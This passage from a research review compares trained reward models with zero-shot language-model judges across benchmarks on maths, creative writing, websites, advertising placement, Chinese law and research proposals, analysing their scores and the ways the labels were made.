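*RewardBench 2* has 1,865 prompts. About 70% are questions from real users that had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. In five of its six categories, a model has to pick the one right response out of four, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The sixth category, called ties, uses questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." A model does well in this category if it rates every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer over another.

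The researchers had each judge choose among the four responses and, separately, rate each one from 1 to 10, then reported the better result. The table compares the highest-scoring trained reward model in their results with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best judge overall, and with the highest score among the four leading judges in each category. It leaves out LMUnit, which the researchers list with the judges, because its developers fine-tuned it for evaluation.

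| Category | Basis of the label | Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Highest judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Two language models agree | 84.6 | 75.5 | 82.7 |
| Precise instructions | Program | 66.3 | 61.9 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | Majority of model answers, then manual check | 77.6 | 89.8 | 89.8 |
| Safety | Written rules, then manual check | 96.7 | 88.1 | 90.9 |
| Focus | Wrong responses answer an altered question | 98.4 | 80.5 | 92.1 |
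| Ties | Hand-written answers | 81.2 | 81.1 | 83.7 |
| Average | | 84.1 | 79.5 | |

An eight-billion-parameter reward model therefore beats Gemini 2.5 Pro by 4.6 points on average but trails it by 12.2 points on mathematics. The mathematics gap is well beyond sampling error, even with only 183 prompts. The 4.4-point gap on precise instructions, measured on 160 prompts, could be due to sampling error.

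The largest gap, 17.9 points, is on focus. In one example, a user asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The right response gives those reasons, while the wrong ones discuss the effects on international relations, the environment or public opinion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 92.1% in this category, much higher than Gemini, so the weakness varies among untrained judges.

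Two of the other gaps may be due more to the test than to the judges. Some requests in the safety category may have triggered the filters that companies put on their models, which would lower a judge's score however well it judged. In the factuality category, the researchers kept a prompt only if GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed on the right response. Claude had therefore endorsed every label when asked which response was most accurate, yet it scored only 73.3% as a judge. A lack of knowledge can't be the main reason for that shortfall, so much of it must come from the wording of the question, the scoring method or chance.

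The six categories in *RewardBench 2* don't measure taste. Factuality, mathematics and precise instructions test correctness, and focus tests whether a response addresses the question. Safety tests agreement with a policy on what a chatbot should refuse, and the researchers left out some areas where people disagree about that policy. The benchmark has no separate category for code. The Chatbot Arena votes remain more direct evidence of taste in everyday chat and of what users prefer in code.

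### Newer models on both sides

The judges in these comparisons are old. In October 2026, *VERA* (2026) still used the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 as its published reference for *RewardBench 2*. Later models are much better at mathematics and code, so the judges' lead on mathematics has probably grown. Changes in the gaps on focus and safety are harder to guess, because those tasks depend less on problem-solving. *DSArena* (2026) compares newer judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5, with people's votes on 500 pairs of data-science reports, but it includes no trained reward model. In a recent comparison on website votes collected by Chi and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash almost matched the trained reward model.

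Trained reward models have improved too. In *Human-AI Curation Synergy*, people verified some labels, and language models guided by those labels then selected 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million for Skywork-Reward-V2. Wizwand's *reward modeling* page, which collects published results, lists a version of the model at 79.8% on the votes from Frick and colleagues, 12 points above GPT-4o's score in 2024 and 13 above Athene's.

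If that figure is sound, the 67% of 2024 was well below the human ceiling, and the trained models of the time still had room to improve. But the votes had been public for some time, and a pool of 40 million pairs could easily contain some of them or others from the same site. Frick and colleagues warned that such leakage was a real possibility and suggested collecting new votes. A fair test would score the new reward models and the new judges on votes cast after both were released.

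### When scale makes up for missing training

A more capable judge can do without training when the task itself determines the right choice. In mathematics, a judge that can work out the answer doesn't need thousands of labels to tell which response people would call correct. Even GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper and weaker version of GPT-4o, picked the correct response in 81% of the MATH pairs, two percentage points more than the trained reward model Athene.

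Experiments for *RewardBench 2* support this explanation. The researchers trained Bradley-Terry reward models from several base models on two collections of preference data, one from Skywork and one from the Tulu project. Starting from the same eight-billion-parameter model, the choice of data made a large difference in some categories and almost none in mathematics:

| Training data | Focus | Safety | Factuality | Mathematics |
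|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 71.3 | 81.1 | 74.3 | 62.3 |
| Skywork | 93.7 | 88.0 | 62.9 | 60.7 |

The base model did matter for mathematics. After training on both collections, a reward model built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen scored 71.6%, about ten points above one built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama and slightly above one built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Qwen was already good at mathematics, and the reward model kept that ability. Focus and safety are also the categories in which Skywork-Reward-V2 most clearly beats the best judge, so training on the labels seems to add something there that general ability doesn't provide.

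Training still helps when the judge and the reward model are the same size. As a judge, Llama-3.1-70B trailed Athene by 3 to 10 points on each of the five tests with checkable answers and by about 2 points on users' votes. Comparing a single base model with and without training would be cleaner, but this result suggests that GPT-4o and Claude caught up because they are more capable in general, which hid the benefit of training.

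Among trained reward models, more parameters do little to make up for a lack of good labels. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports Skywork models' scores on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the length and style of responses. An older Skywork model with 27 billion parameters, trained on about 80,000 preference pairs, scored 67.6%, while the smallest model in the newer series, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 74.4%. Within the newer series, going from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on a Qwen3 base raised the score by 8.2 points.

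Further training on the wrong kind of labels can also make a capable judge worse. *VERA* adapted judges using another set of model-written judgments and preferences from Chatbot Arena, with no training aimed at safety. On the safety category of *RewardBench 2*, the eight-billion-parameter judge fell from 81.4% to 50.4%, and the 14-billion-parameter judge from 81.1% to 57.3%. Training on everyday votes may lead a judge to favour the more forthcoming response, even when the correct choice is a refusal.

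The gain from reward-model training may depend on how good the model was beforehand. Wizwand's *Preference Prediction on RewardBench 2* lists scores for two eight-billion-parameter models before and after what appears to be the same reward-model training. The weaker model, from the Tulu project, rose from about 35% to 45.6%, while Qwen3-8B fell from 69.7% to 67.6%.

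## Why do studies of creative writing disagree about the gap?

Training on people's choices should help more with stories than with mathematics, because a story has no right answer for a capable judge to work out. In *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026), trained reward models agreed with Reddit users' votes on stories 78% of the time, compared with 73% for the best zero-shot judge. But on WritingPreferenceBench, a 2025 benchmark of expert scores, reward models that output a single number averaged 52.7%, slightly below the zero-shot judges' 53.9%. The most likely reason for the difference is that the LitBench models were trained on the same kind of label used in the test, while the reward models tested on WritingPreferenceBench were trained on other kinds of data.

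### Votes on Reddit stories

LitBench uses pairs of stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where one user posts a premise and others reply with stories. Upvotes depend partly on when a story appeared and how many people saw it, so Fein and colleagues filtered the pairs. They dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes, fewer than 50 words or more than 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads). The two stories' upvotes had to differ by at least 25%, and the winner, the story with more upvotes, had to be the newer one, so that it had won despite having less time to collect votes. The winner was still the longer story in 65% of pairs. To keep length from predicting the winner, they discarded pairs until winners were longer about as often as they were shorter.

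Filtering left 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs from later. The researchers also trained a one-billion-parameter model on much larger sets with weaker filters. Agreement levelled off at 65% without the timing rule and at 70% without the length correction.

To get the best out of the zero-shot judges, they also compared six prompts for each model family on 500 pairs from the training data and kept the most accurate one. Three of the prompts asked directly which story Reddit users would upvote. The judges wrote an explanation before giving their choice and received each pair in both orders. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.1%, four other large models scored 70% to 71%, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 58.1%.

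A Bradley-Terry model built on an eight-billion-parameter Llama reached 78%, which is 5 points above the best judge and about 20 above a judge of the same size. The larger gap far exceeds the 6 points that Mahan and colleagues gained by training a Llama of that size on GPT-4's ratings, so Llama seems to have had much more to learn about Reddit users' preferences than about GPT-4's.

Some of the preferences the reward model had to learn are specific to the forum. Fein and colleagues fitted a simple model to 32 automatically discovered features of the story pairs, and it predicted 61.2% of the votes on new pairs. Voters tended to favour a protagonist's inner thoughts, dark humour in dialogue and stories that comment on their own telling. They tended to vote against first-person narration and long explanations of an invented world. There is no obvious reason why a general-purpose judge would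 score a story lower for being in the first person.

The researchers then tested whether the trained model's judgments generalised to new stories and other readers. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the model selected the best and worst. In an online study, 46 crowdworkers preferred the story rated best over the one rated worst 56.4% of the time. This is a weak preference, given that the two stories were the extremes from a set of dozens.

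### Expert scores on matched texts

WritingPreferenceBench has 1,200 pairs of texts in English and 600 in Chinese. Experts scored each text from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant original work of professional quality. The two texts in a pair are similar in length and equally correct, so a model can't find the winner by spotting errors. The eight genres include creative writing, such as fiction, poetry and scripts, but also advertising copy, product manuals and CVs.

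The benchmark's best-known result, 81.8% for generative reward models, is the English score of a single model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, which writes out its reasoning before its verdict. The same model scored 73.3% in Chinese, and the three generative reward models averaged about 65% over both languages. The best zero-shot judge, ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro, scored about the same as that average, with 68.7% in English and 62.5% in Chinese.

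The zero-shot judges' average of 53.9% is close to the 50% expected from guessing, but their scores varied widely by genre and language. On promotional writing, they averaged 37.5% in Chinese, where all 14 judges scored below 50%, and almost 60% in English. On fiction, they did better in Chinese, averaging 66% compared with 53% in English. The scores far below 50% suggest that the judges shared a preference opposite to the annotators', which training on the labels could correct.

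Other differences between genres are probably noise. For instance, judges scored as low as 17.4% on English scripts, but that genre seems to contain only 23 pairs, since almost all the scores in it are multiples of 1/23.

Newer judges have not done much better. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong et al., 2026) tested eight judges on 263 pairs sampled from WritingPreferenceBench. With a plain prompt, agreement ranged from 51.1% for GPT-4o-mini to 63.9% for Qwen3-32B in thinking mode. GPT-5.2 scored 52.7%, within sampling error of chance. The judges' average stayed at about 58% when they were given scoring criteria.

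Position bias accounts for some of the low scores. DeepSeek-V4-Flash picked the same position in both orders on 62% of the pairs, and each of those pairs counts as half right. Its overall score of 58.4% therefore implies that it agreed with the experts on about 72% of the pairs where its verdict held:

(58.4 − 0.5 × 62) / 38 = 0.72

Those pairs may have been easier than the rest. But the same calculation gives only about 55% for GPT-5.2 and 57% for Kimi-K2.6, which was inconsistent on just 11% of pairs. Even when these two judges were consistent, they often disagreed with the experts.

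### What the reward models had trained on

LitBench's reward models were trained on labels from the same source as its test, an advantage that none of the reward models in the WritingPreferenceBench comparison had. One of those, AceMath-7B, which Nvidia built for mathematics, scored 46.8% in English and 53.5% in Chinese. Its scores are weak evidence of how well a reward model can learn literary taste.

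Fein and colleagues ran their best LitBench model on five sets of writing-quality labels that other researchers had collected, mostly for AI-generated text. Agreement ranged from 47.2% to 66.8% across the sets and was 52.0% over all 4,736 pairs. This is 26 points below the model's score on Reddit votes and almost the same as the average of the single-number reward models on WritingPreferenceBench.

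*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite test, using reward models trained for other purposes to predict the LitBench votes. Six published reward models scored between 57.4% and 69.8%. Google's Gemma3-12B, with no reward-model training, scored 67.0% and beat all of them except UltraRM-13B, from the UltraFeedback project. One version of that project's reward model was trained partly on Reddit upvotes, so UltraRM-13B's lead may also come from training on similar labels.

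Training a model on one group's preferences can make it worse at predicting another's, even when people supplied both sets of labels. The same researchers trained Gemma on human critiques from HelpSteer3. Its agreement with HelpSteer3's labels rose from 71.3% to 74.3%, but agreement with the Reddit votes fell from 67.0% to 63.8%. When they trained it on a mixture of 60,000 pairs that included some LitBench data, their best method raised agreement with the votes to 69.6%, below the 78% from training on LitBench alone.

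In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern on a test in which a model picks the best of four stories. They trained reward models on about 100,000 pairs of stories. Some labels came from readership figures and some from a language model's choices. Others assumed that a story was better if a person wrote it or if it was written with a person's version as a guide. Their best model, built on Qwen3-8B, scored 75.0%, compared with 53.5% for Qwen3-8B without this training and 66.3% for GPT-4o. Eight existing reward models scored between 14.9% and 49.7%. The test labels may favour language-model judges, because four language models produced the initial rankings of the AI-written stories. People then checked the rankings and replaced them where the models strongly disagreed.

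*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues at Alibaba, 2026) used 500 pairs labelled by professional screenwriters. Its best reward model, which reasons before giving a verdict, scored 68.3%, compared with 62.0% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Test, with chance level | Best zero-shot judge | Other reward models | Best model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LitBench votes, 50% | 73.1 | 57.4 to 69.8 | 78 |
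| Best of four stories, 25% | 66.3 | 14.9 to 49.7 | 75.0 |
| Screenwriters' choices, 50% | 62.0 | | 68.3 |
| WritingPreferenceBench, English, 50% | 68.7 | up to 81.8 | |

Models trained for the task beat the best zero-shot judge in every case, by about 5 to 9 points. General reward models usually scored lower than the best judge when tested on labels unlike those they were trained on.

Two results fit this explanation less well. One is that the Alibaba researchers also trained Bradley-Terry models on story preferences, and these agreed with the screenwriters' choices only 52% to 54% of the time. A shortage of human labels may explain this. Screenwriters labelled just over 4,000 pairs, and most of the additional labels came from pairs on which several language models agreed. A few thousand human labels had not been enough for Wang and colleagues' summary-trained reward model either.

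The other is RM-R1's 81.8%, which it achieved without training on the benchmark's labels. RM-R1 seems to do less well on other tests of writing. In the *EnGRICH* comparison, a 14-billion-parameter version scored 65.1% on LitBench and 58.9% on a separate set of writing-quality labels. Writing out criteria first also doesn't guarantee a high score on WritingPreferenceBench. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports 60.3% and 63.2% for two reward models that do this, both below Doubao-1.5-Pro. The 81.8% is therefore a poor guide to what generative reward models usually achieve, though it may be genuine.

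### Other differences between the benchmarks

Upvotes and expert scores probably differ in how noisy they are. A vote total combines the reactions of many readers, and LitBench keeps only pairs with a clear margin, whereas a score from a few experts depends more on who they were. Random noise in the labels moves every model's agreement towards 50%. It could therefore explain why judges score lower on WritingPreferenceBench and why any gap there is smaller, but it can't by itself explain why the untrained judge scores higher than the trained models. Training can still help when the labels come from experts, as the screenwriters' choices show.

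People wrote the stories in LitBench, while language models wrote the texts in WritingPreferenceBench. A reward model trained on human writing may rely on differences that are rare between two AI-written texts. The weak result in the crowdworker study and the low scores on other researchers' labels are both consistent with this. But those tests changed the people judging as well as the writing. Separating the two effects would require expert scores for the Reddit pairs, or votes from the same forum on AI-written stories.

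Length is a less likely explanation, because both benchmarks control for it. Always picking the longer text would score about 50% on LitBench and should help little on WritingPreferenceBench, where the two texts in each pair are similar in length.

Matching texts for correctness removes the errors that general-purpose judges and reward models are good at finding, which should lower scores for both. But errors don't seem to decide most LitBench pairs. When Fein and colleagues read 50 of them, the losing stories were often dry or confusing, and only occasionally ungrammatical or incoherent. Claude still agreed with the votes 73% of the time.

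### Whether reasoning helps with matters of taste

Written reasoning lets a judge check a calculation, but it is less clearly useful for judging which story people enjoyed more. On LitBench, a generative reward model that gave only a letter scored about 78%, while one that wrote its reasoning first scored 72%. But on the screenwriters' choices, the reasoning model beat a Bradley-Terry model of the same size by 14 points.

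Much of this conflict may come from how the models learned to reason. LitBench's reasoning model learned to imitate explanations written by GPT-4.1. The Alibaba model also began by imitating another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and scored 63.1% at that stage. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts then raised its score to 68.3%.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, compared imitation with reinforcement learning. They first trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 21,000 LitBench pairs, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used its verdicts as labels for smaller models. A four-billion-parameter Qwen3 matched 60.0% of these labels when it reasoned without further training, 64.7% after training to imitate a larger model's reasoning, and 83.2% after reinforcement learning. In a separate reinforcement-learning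 run, it matched 64.5% after 100 steps, no better than with imitation, and 82.3% after 300.

The 83.2% measures agreement with another model, so it can't be set beside the 78% on LitBench. If the small model's disagreements with the large one had nothing to do with the large one's mistakes, it would agree with the actual votes about 69% of the time:

0.832 × 0.79 + 0.168 × 0.21 = 0.69

The true figure is probably higher, because both kinds of error are likely to occur in the closest pairs. Raychev and colleagues also found that reasoning models matched the labels better than letter-only models at every size. But they trained the letter-only models by imitation and the reasoning models by reinforcement, so the training method could explain some or all of the difference.

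Reasoning before giving a verdict helps zero-shot judges little or not at all. On WritingPreferenceBench, OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% in English with its reasoning effort set to high, about 20 points below Doubao-1.5-Pro, which does not reason first. In the later test on 263 pairs, Qwen3-32B scored 61.6% without its thinking mode and 63.9% with it, a difference too small to show a clear benefit. The content of a judge's explanation may matter more than whether it writes one. On LitBench, verdicts were more often right when the explanation discussed the plot, but most other features of the explanations had little connection with accuracy.

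*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models adapt to differing preferences, is evidence against reasoning as a general solution. One generative model scored about the same on reasoning tasks as a version of Skywork-V2, which gives each response a number (65.7% and 65.9%), but scored lower on writing (62.4% and 67.7%). The researchers suggest that generative models can miss the relevant style when long texts differ in many details of phrasing and format. The best model in *StoryAlign* also gives each story a score without written reasoning, and it scored more than 21 points higher than its untrained base model.

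## What happens on specialised tasks such as law, websites and advertising?

On websites and advertising, reward models trained on people's choices from the same task beat the zero-shot judges by only 1 to 5 points. In law, where the reward models had learned from general preferences, the best judge was ahead by 8.6 points. Both results fit the explanation given for creative writing, that training helps most when the training and test labels come from the same source. But each study also has results that fit it less well, and some of the differences come from the evidence the models received or from how the researchers made the labels.

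### Websites that people had tried before voting

The website votes come from Code Arena, where a user describes a site and two unnamed models each build one. Chi and colleagues used 6,858 votes from July 2026, all from users who had spent one to ten minutes trying the sites. A judge given only the code lacks much of the information those users reacted to.

The researchers supplied some of it by having a software agent take up to 30 actions on each site, such as clicking, typing and scrolling, and recording the screen. The table shows how agreement with the votes changed.

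| Evidence | Gemini 3 Flash (judge) | Trained reward model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 65.6 | 68.2 | 2.6 |
| Code, screenshot and recording | 69.1 | 70.2 | 1.1 |

With a recording, the judge did better than the reward model that had only the code. A single screenshot raised the judge to 67.6%. So part of its shortfall on code alone came from missing evidence rather than from a poor model of what people like. The paper also reports 69.7% for a reward model given the full code and, in one sentence, 70.8% for the best reward model, so the gaps may be somewhat wider than the table shows.

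The reward model gained less from the recordings, perhaps because its input was limited to 32,768 tokens per site and images use up some of them. When the researchers supplied the full source code, about 10% of the inputs reached the limit without a recording and 60% with one. Inputs that reached the limit could lose some of the code.

In further experiments on votes about games, a reward model that received no code agreed with 64.4% of votes when it was given only the first frame of a recording, 67.8% with the first four frames and 69.3% with all 26, which cover about five seconds. The agent's written notes on what it was doing made almost no difference. The quality of the recordings mattered more, since agreement fell by about 3 points when the researchers used ones made by a weaker agent. That drop is larger than the gap between the judge and the reward model.

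Recordings did not help every judge. GPT 5.6 Luna did well with code alone, and neither screenshots nor recordings improved its agreement significantly. Chi and colleagues suspect that it is optimised for code and makes poor use of images.

The researchers chose both judges partly because they were cheap, so a more capable judge might close the remaining gap. On the related task of finding game features that did not work, the largest GPT 5.6 model detected 71.1% of them and Luna detected 65.2%, but the researchers did not try the larger model on the votes. The reward model could improve too, since a 27-billion-parameter version scored 71.4% on the games and the nine-billion-parameter version scored 70.2%.

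### Where to put an advertisement

*LLMAdBench* tests a narrower preference, for where an advertisement appears relative to a chatbot's response. Both versions in a pair contain the same response and advertise the same product. They differ only in the advertisement's position and in small wording changes that make it fit. The four positions are before the response, early in it, late in it and after it. The benchmark includes all six pairs of positions for each of 258 conversations, once with the advertisement marked as sponsored and once without the mark.

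Students and researchers then answered six questions about each pair: which version read more naturally, made the advertisement easier to notice, kept the response more useful, made them more likely to click, seemed more trustworthy, and was better overall in their view. They could also answer that the two versions were tied, so chance agreement is 33%.

Eight large models served as zero-shot judges. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with DPO on about 80% of the conversations and tested it on the rest. When people had called a pair a tie, the training treated "tie" as the better output and choosing either version as the worse one.

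| % agreement, all six questions | Marked as sponsored | Unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest judge (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | 44.0 | 46.2 |
| Best judge | 48.1 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 50.3 (GPT-5.4) |
| Majority vote of the eight judges | 47.9 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 40.3 | 36.5 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 50.5 | 55.8 |

Qwen3-8B ranked below all eight judges before training and above them all afterwards. A majority vote did no better than the best single judge, because the judges share many errors. Swapping the order of the two versions also changed the judges' verdicts on an average of 29% of the marked comparisons and 34% of the unmarked ones. Grok 4.1, the most consistent judge, still changed its verdict about a quarter of the time.

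The trained model's lead on marked advertisements is only 2.4 points. A significance test gives a probability below 1% that such a difference would arise by chance, but it treats about 3,700 judgments as independent. Those judgments come from about 50 conversations, and each pair supplies an answer to all six questions. Fifty conversations would yield about 1,900 judgments, so the test also appears to count each pair in both orders. The uncertainty is therefore larger than the test suggests. The 5.4-point lead on unmarked advertisements is less likely to be due to chance.

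The trained model does not lead on every question. When the advertisements were marked, GPT-5.4 agreed with people's overall preference 55.1% of the time and the trained model 53.6%. GPT-5.4 was also 3 points ahead on which version read more naturally. When the advertisements were not marked, the trained model led on overall preference (59.1%, against 55.3% for Kimi-K3, the best judge) and on which advertisement was easier to notice (70.3%, against 64.8% for Gemini).

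The judges' preferred position may explain this difference. People liked unmarked advertisements best late in the response and marked ones best after it. Seven of the eight judges favoured the end in both cases. This suited marked advertisements, so training had less to correct there.

The trained model's advantage over GPT-5.4 also depends on the ties. People called a tie in about 20% of the marked comparisons and 17% of the unmarked ones, an estimate based on the models' overall scores and their scores on each kind of answer. GPT-5.4 identified fewer than 4% of these ties, although its prompt included an instruction to choose a tie when uncertain. The trained model identified 20.5% of the ties in marked comparisons and 52.5% of those in unmarked ones.

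Where people did have a preference, GPT-5.4 picked their choice slightly more often than the trained model did:

| % of people's choices matched, ties excluded | GPT-5.4 | Trained Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Marked as sponsored | 59 | 58 |
| Unmarked | 60 | 56 |

So the trained model's entire lead over GPT-5.4 comes from learning when people were indifferent. GPT-5.4 would not necessarily win if neither model could call a tie, because the trained model answered "tie" on some comparisons where people had a preference, and it would get some of those right if forced to choose. But a developer who needs only a winner for each pair should not expect a 5-point lead.

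### In law, the best judges beat the reward models

*LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,331 pairs of responses to questions about Chinese law. The questions cover 41 kinds of task in five groups: knowledge (e.g. reciting a statute), understanding (e.g. extracting a timeline from a case), analysis (e.g. identifying the disputed issues), decision (e.g. predicting a prison sentence) and writing (e.g. drafting an indictment).

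To create the labels, annotators with legal training used a reference answer for each question to write scoring criteria. About 30 language models wrote responses, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored most of them against the criteria. A program scored the responses for reciting statutes and predicting sentences, which account for 182 of the pairs. The researchers then paired responses whose scores clearly differed and had law students check the pairs. They kept a pair only if the student agreed with the automatic score.

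The table gives the percentage of labelled winners that each model picked. The first model is the most accurate judge, the second is the best judge from OpenAI, and the third is a small judge. The last two are the best of the nine trained reward models.

| Model | Knowledge | Understanding | Analysis | Decision | Writing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.8 | 81.4 | 87.0 | 87.5 | 82.7 | 86.9 |
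| GPT-5.5 | 93.0 | 78.7 | 88.1 | 73.0 | 81.9 | 83.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.5 | 68.9 | 80.0 | 76.9 | 70.6 | 75.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 77.1 | 70.6 | 84.1 | 79.7 | 72.6 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3-Nemotron-8B-BRRM | 78.4 | 73.5 | 83.2 | 76.5 | 75.8 | 78.3 |

On legal tasks, fourteen zero-shot judges did better than every trained reward model. Huang and colleagues think this is probably because good legal preference data is scarce and preferences learned from general conversation hardly transfer to law.

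Model size explains at least as much. None of the nine reward models has more than eight billion parameters, while most of the judges that outperform them are far larger. Claude's lead over the Skywork model is widest on knowledge, at 14.7 points, and narrowest on analysis, at 2.9. A larger model probably knows more statutes, and preference training is a poor way to teach them. As in mathematics, a judge with the right knowledge can often work out which response is correct.

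The labelling method may also favour language-model judges. The researchers dropped pairs where Gemini and the law student preferred different responses, so the benchmark contains few cases in which lawyers and language models would disagree. For writing tasks, the students could also read the language model's reasons for its scores. Huang and colleagues found no sign that judges favoured their own responses, but that doesn't rule out a preference that several language models share.

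In a second check on 5% of the pairs, human annotators agreed with each other about 79% of the time when they could call a tie, and 84% when ties were left out. Claude's 86.9% is higher than both figures. This is possible because the benchmark's labels had already been filtered for agreement, and it doesn't show that Claude judges legal work better than a law student.

### Judging research proposals

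Research proposals have no reference answer, and zero-shot judges did little better than guessing when comparing them. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score AI safety project proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Each researcher scored the proposals alone from 1 to 5, discussed disagreements with a colleague and revised the scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart.

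Claude Fable 5 matched 60% of these preferences, the highest score of any model, while the researchers' own agreement was an estimated 77%. Almost all the other models scored within the range expected from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest on general tests of AI agents. Because there were so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the ranking of the models is unreliable.

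Fable 5's errors were concentrated in one kind of pair. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals responded to different questions. Its overall score then implies that it got only about four of the other 18 right, where both proposals responded to the same question:

(0.60 × 92 − 0.69 × 74) / 18 = 0.23

Baig and colleagues told both the researchers and the models not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question, but the models' explanations suggest that they often did so anyway. Removing the question from the prompt improved the models' results on these pairs by 17 points. Favouring the response that best addresses the question is usually sensible in everyday chat, but here it made the models' judgements worse.

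The human figure of 77% also needs care. Only 50 of the 92 pairs had another researcher who had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues estimated the figure from scores that could come from two different people. On those 50 pairs, a direct comparison gave 83%. But before any discussion or filtering, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time on proposals for the same question. The models did not discuss the proposals, and one of *TASTE*'s authors accepted online that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked to each other.

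Baig and colleagues did not train a reward model, so their benchmark cannot show the gap between trained reward models and zero-shot judges. *TIGER* (2026), a study of personalised research ideas, suggests that a reward model would have something to learn. Its reward models all started from the same 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, but each learned from a different annotator's ratings. Two annotators were PhD researchers and three were language models.

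| % agreement with | Trained on own ratings | Trained on the other researcher's | Trained on a language model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 76.6 | 74.7 | 54.4 to 67.1 |
| Second researcher | 80.0 | 74.6 | 45.8 to 62.0 |

Reward models trained on another researcher's ratings did almost as well as those trained on the researcher's own, while those trained on a language model's ratings did much worse. The reward model trained on ratings from Haiku, a small Claude model, agreed with Haiku 91.7% of the time but with the second researcher only 45.8%. It had learned Haiku's preferences, which differed from that researcher's. *TIGER* included only two researchers, who may have similar interests, so it can't show how widely their preferences are shared.

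Language models also differ from researchers when choosing what to work on next. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) gave models a project's goal and current results and compared their choices with the directions the project's authors had proposed. The differences largely remained under other prompts, even ones that asked about the authors' preferences, and some appeared in several models. Trehan and Chopra do not treat the authors' choices as correct, so the models' choices may be just as good, but a judge with such preferences would still predict the authors' choices poorly.

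### The same model before and after training

Most of these studies compare small trained models with much larger judges, but the advertising and legal studies also allow a comparison between trained and untrained versions of Qwen3-8B. Some of the reward models in the legal study were trained on 39,000 pairs of legal responses, with labels based on how GPT-5.2 scored the responses against reference answers.

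| Test | Starting model | Training labels | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising, marked | Qwen3-8B | People's answers in the benchmark | 40.3 | 50.5 |
| Advertising, unmarked | Qwen3-8B | People's answers in the benchmark | 36.5 | 55.8 |
| Law | Qwen3-8B | General preferences (Skywork) | 75.7 | 78.1 |
| Law | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5.2, Bradley-Terry model | 75.7 | 73.0 |
| Law | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5.2, generative model | 75.7 | 79.0 |
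| Law | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5.2, Bradley-Terry model | 65.8 | 72.6 |
| Law | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5.2, generative model | 65.8 | 70.8 |

Training on people's answers from the same benchmark added 10 to 19 points, much more than any of the training did in law. Part of that gain came from correcting a severe position bias. On unmarked advertisements, the untrained Qwen3-8B agreed with people only 12% of the time when they preferred the first version, but 67% of the time when they preferred the second. Training that presents each pair in both orders can greatly improve such a model's agreement with people, even if the model learns little about advertising.

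General preferences did transfer to law to some extent. The Skywork model was 2.4 points more accurate than Qwen3-8B without reward-model training, and the smallest Llama model, with three billion parameters, scored 56.2% as a judge and 71.4% in its Skywork version. An older Skywork model was no better than the Llama model it started from. So it seems too strong to say that general preferences hardly transfer, at least for the newer reward models. Their gains were too small to make up for the much greater ability of the best judges.

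A clearer exception is the Bradley-Terry model trained on 39,000 legal pairs, which scored 73.0%, down from 75.7% for the same model with no training. But the training pairs resemble the test pairs more in subject than in task. About 33,000 of them come from exam questions, which supply only 54 of the 1,331 test pairs. The training responses also came from two models, while the test responses came from about 30. The generative model, which learned from the same pairs while still writing out its reasoning, improved to 79.0%. The Llama experiment showed a similar contrast on unfamiliar problems.

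On the weaker Qwen2.5-7B, both kinds of reward model improved by 5 to 7 points, and the Bradley-Terry model did better. The gain from training therefore depends on the base model as well as the labels. A weak judge has more to gain from rough legal labels, possibly because a stronger one already knows most of what it could learn from them.

In law, adding a reference answer to the prompt helped Qwen3-8B more than either kind of training, raising its agreement to 82.3%. It also raised Claude Opus 4.7's agreement from 86.9% to 91.8%. The people who wrote the scoring criteria had used these reference answers, so a judge without them lacked some of the evidence behind the labels, much like a judge given a website's code but not the working site.

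## Why does an untrained judge miss preferences that training picks up?

An untrained judge may lack information about whose preferences to predict, may favour certain styles, or may fail to identify the correct answer. Different judges also tend to make the same mistakes, so using several helps little. Training on labels corrects some of these problems better than others. How much each problem lowers a judge's agreement with human preferences depends on how much people agree among themselves.

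### How disagreement among people limits agreement with them

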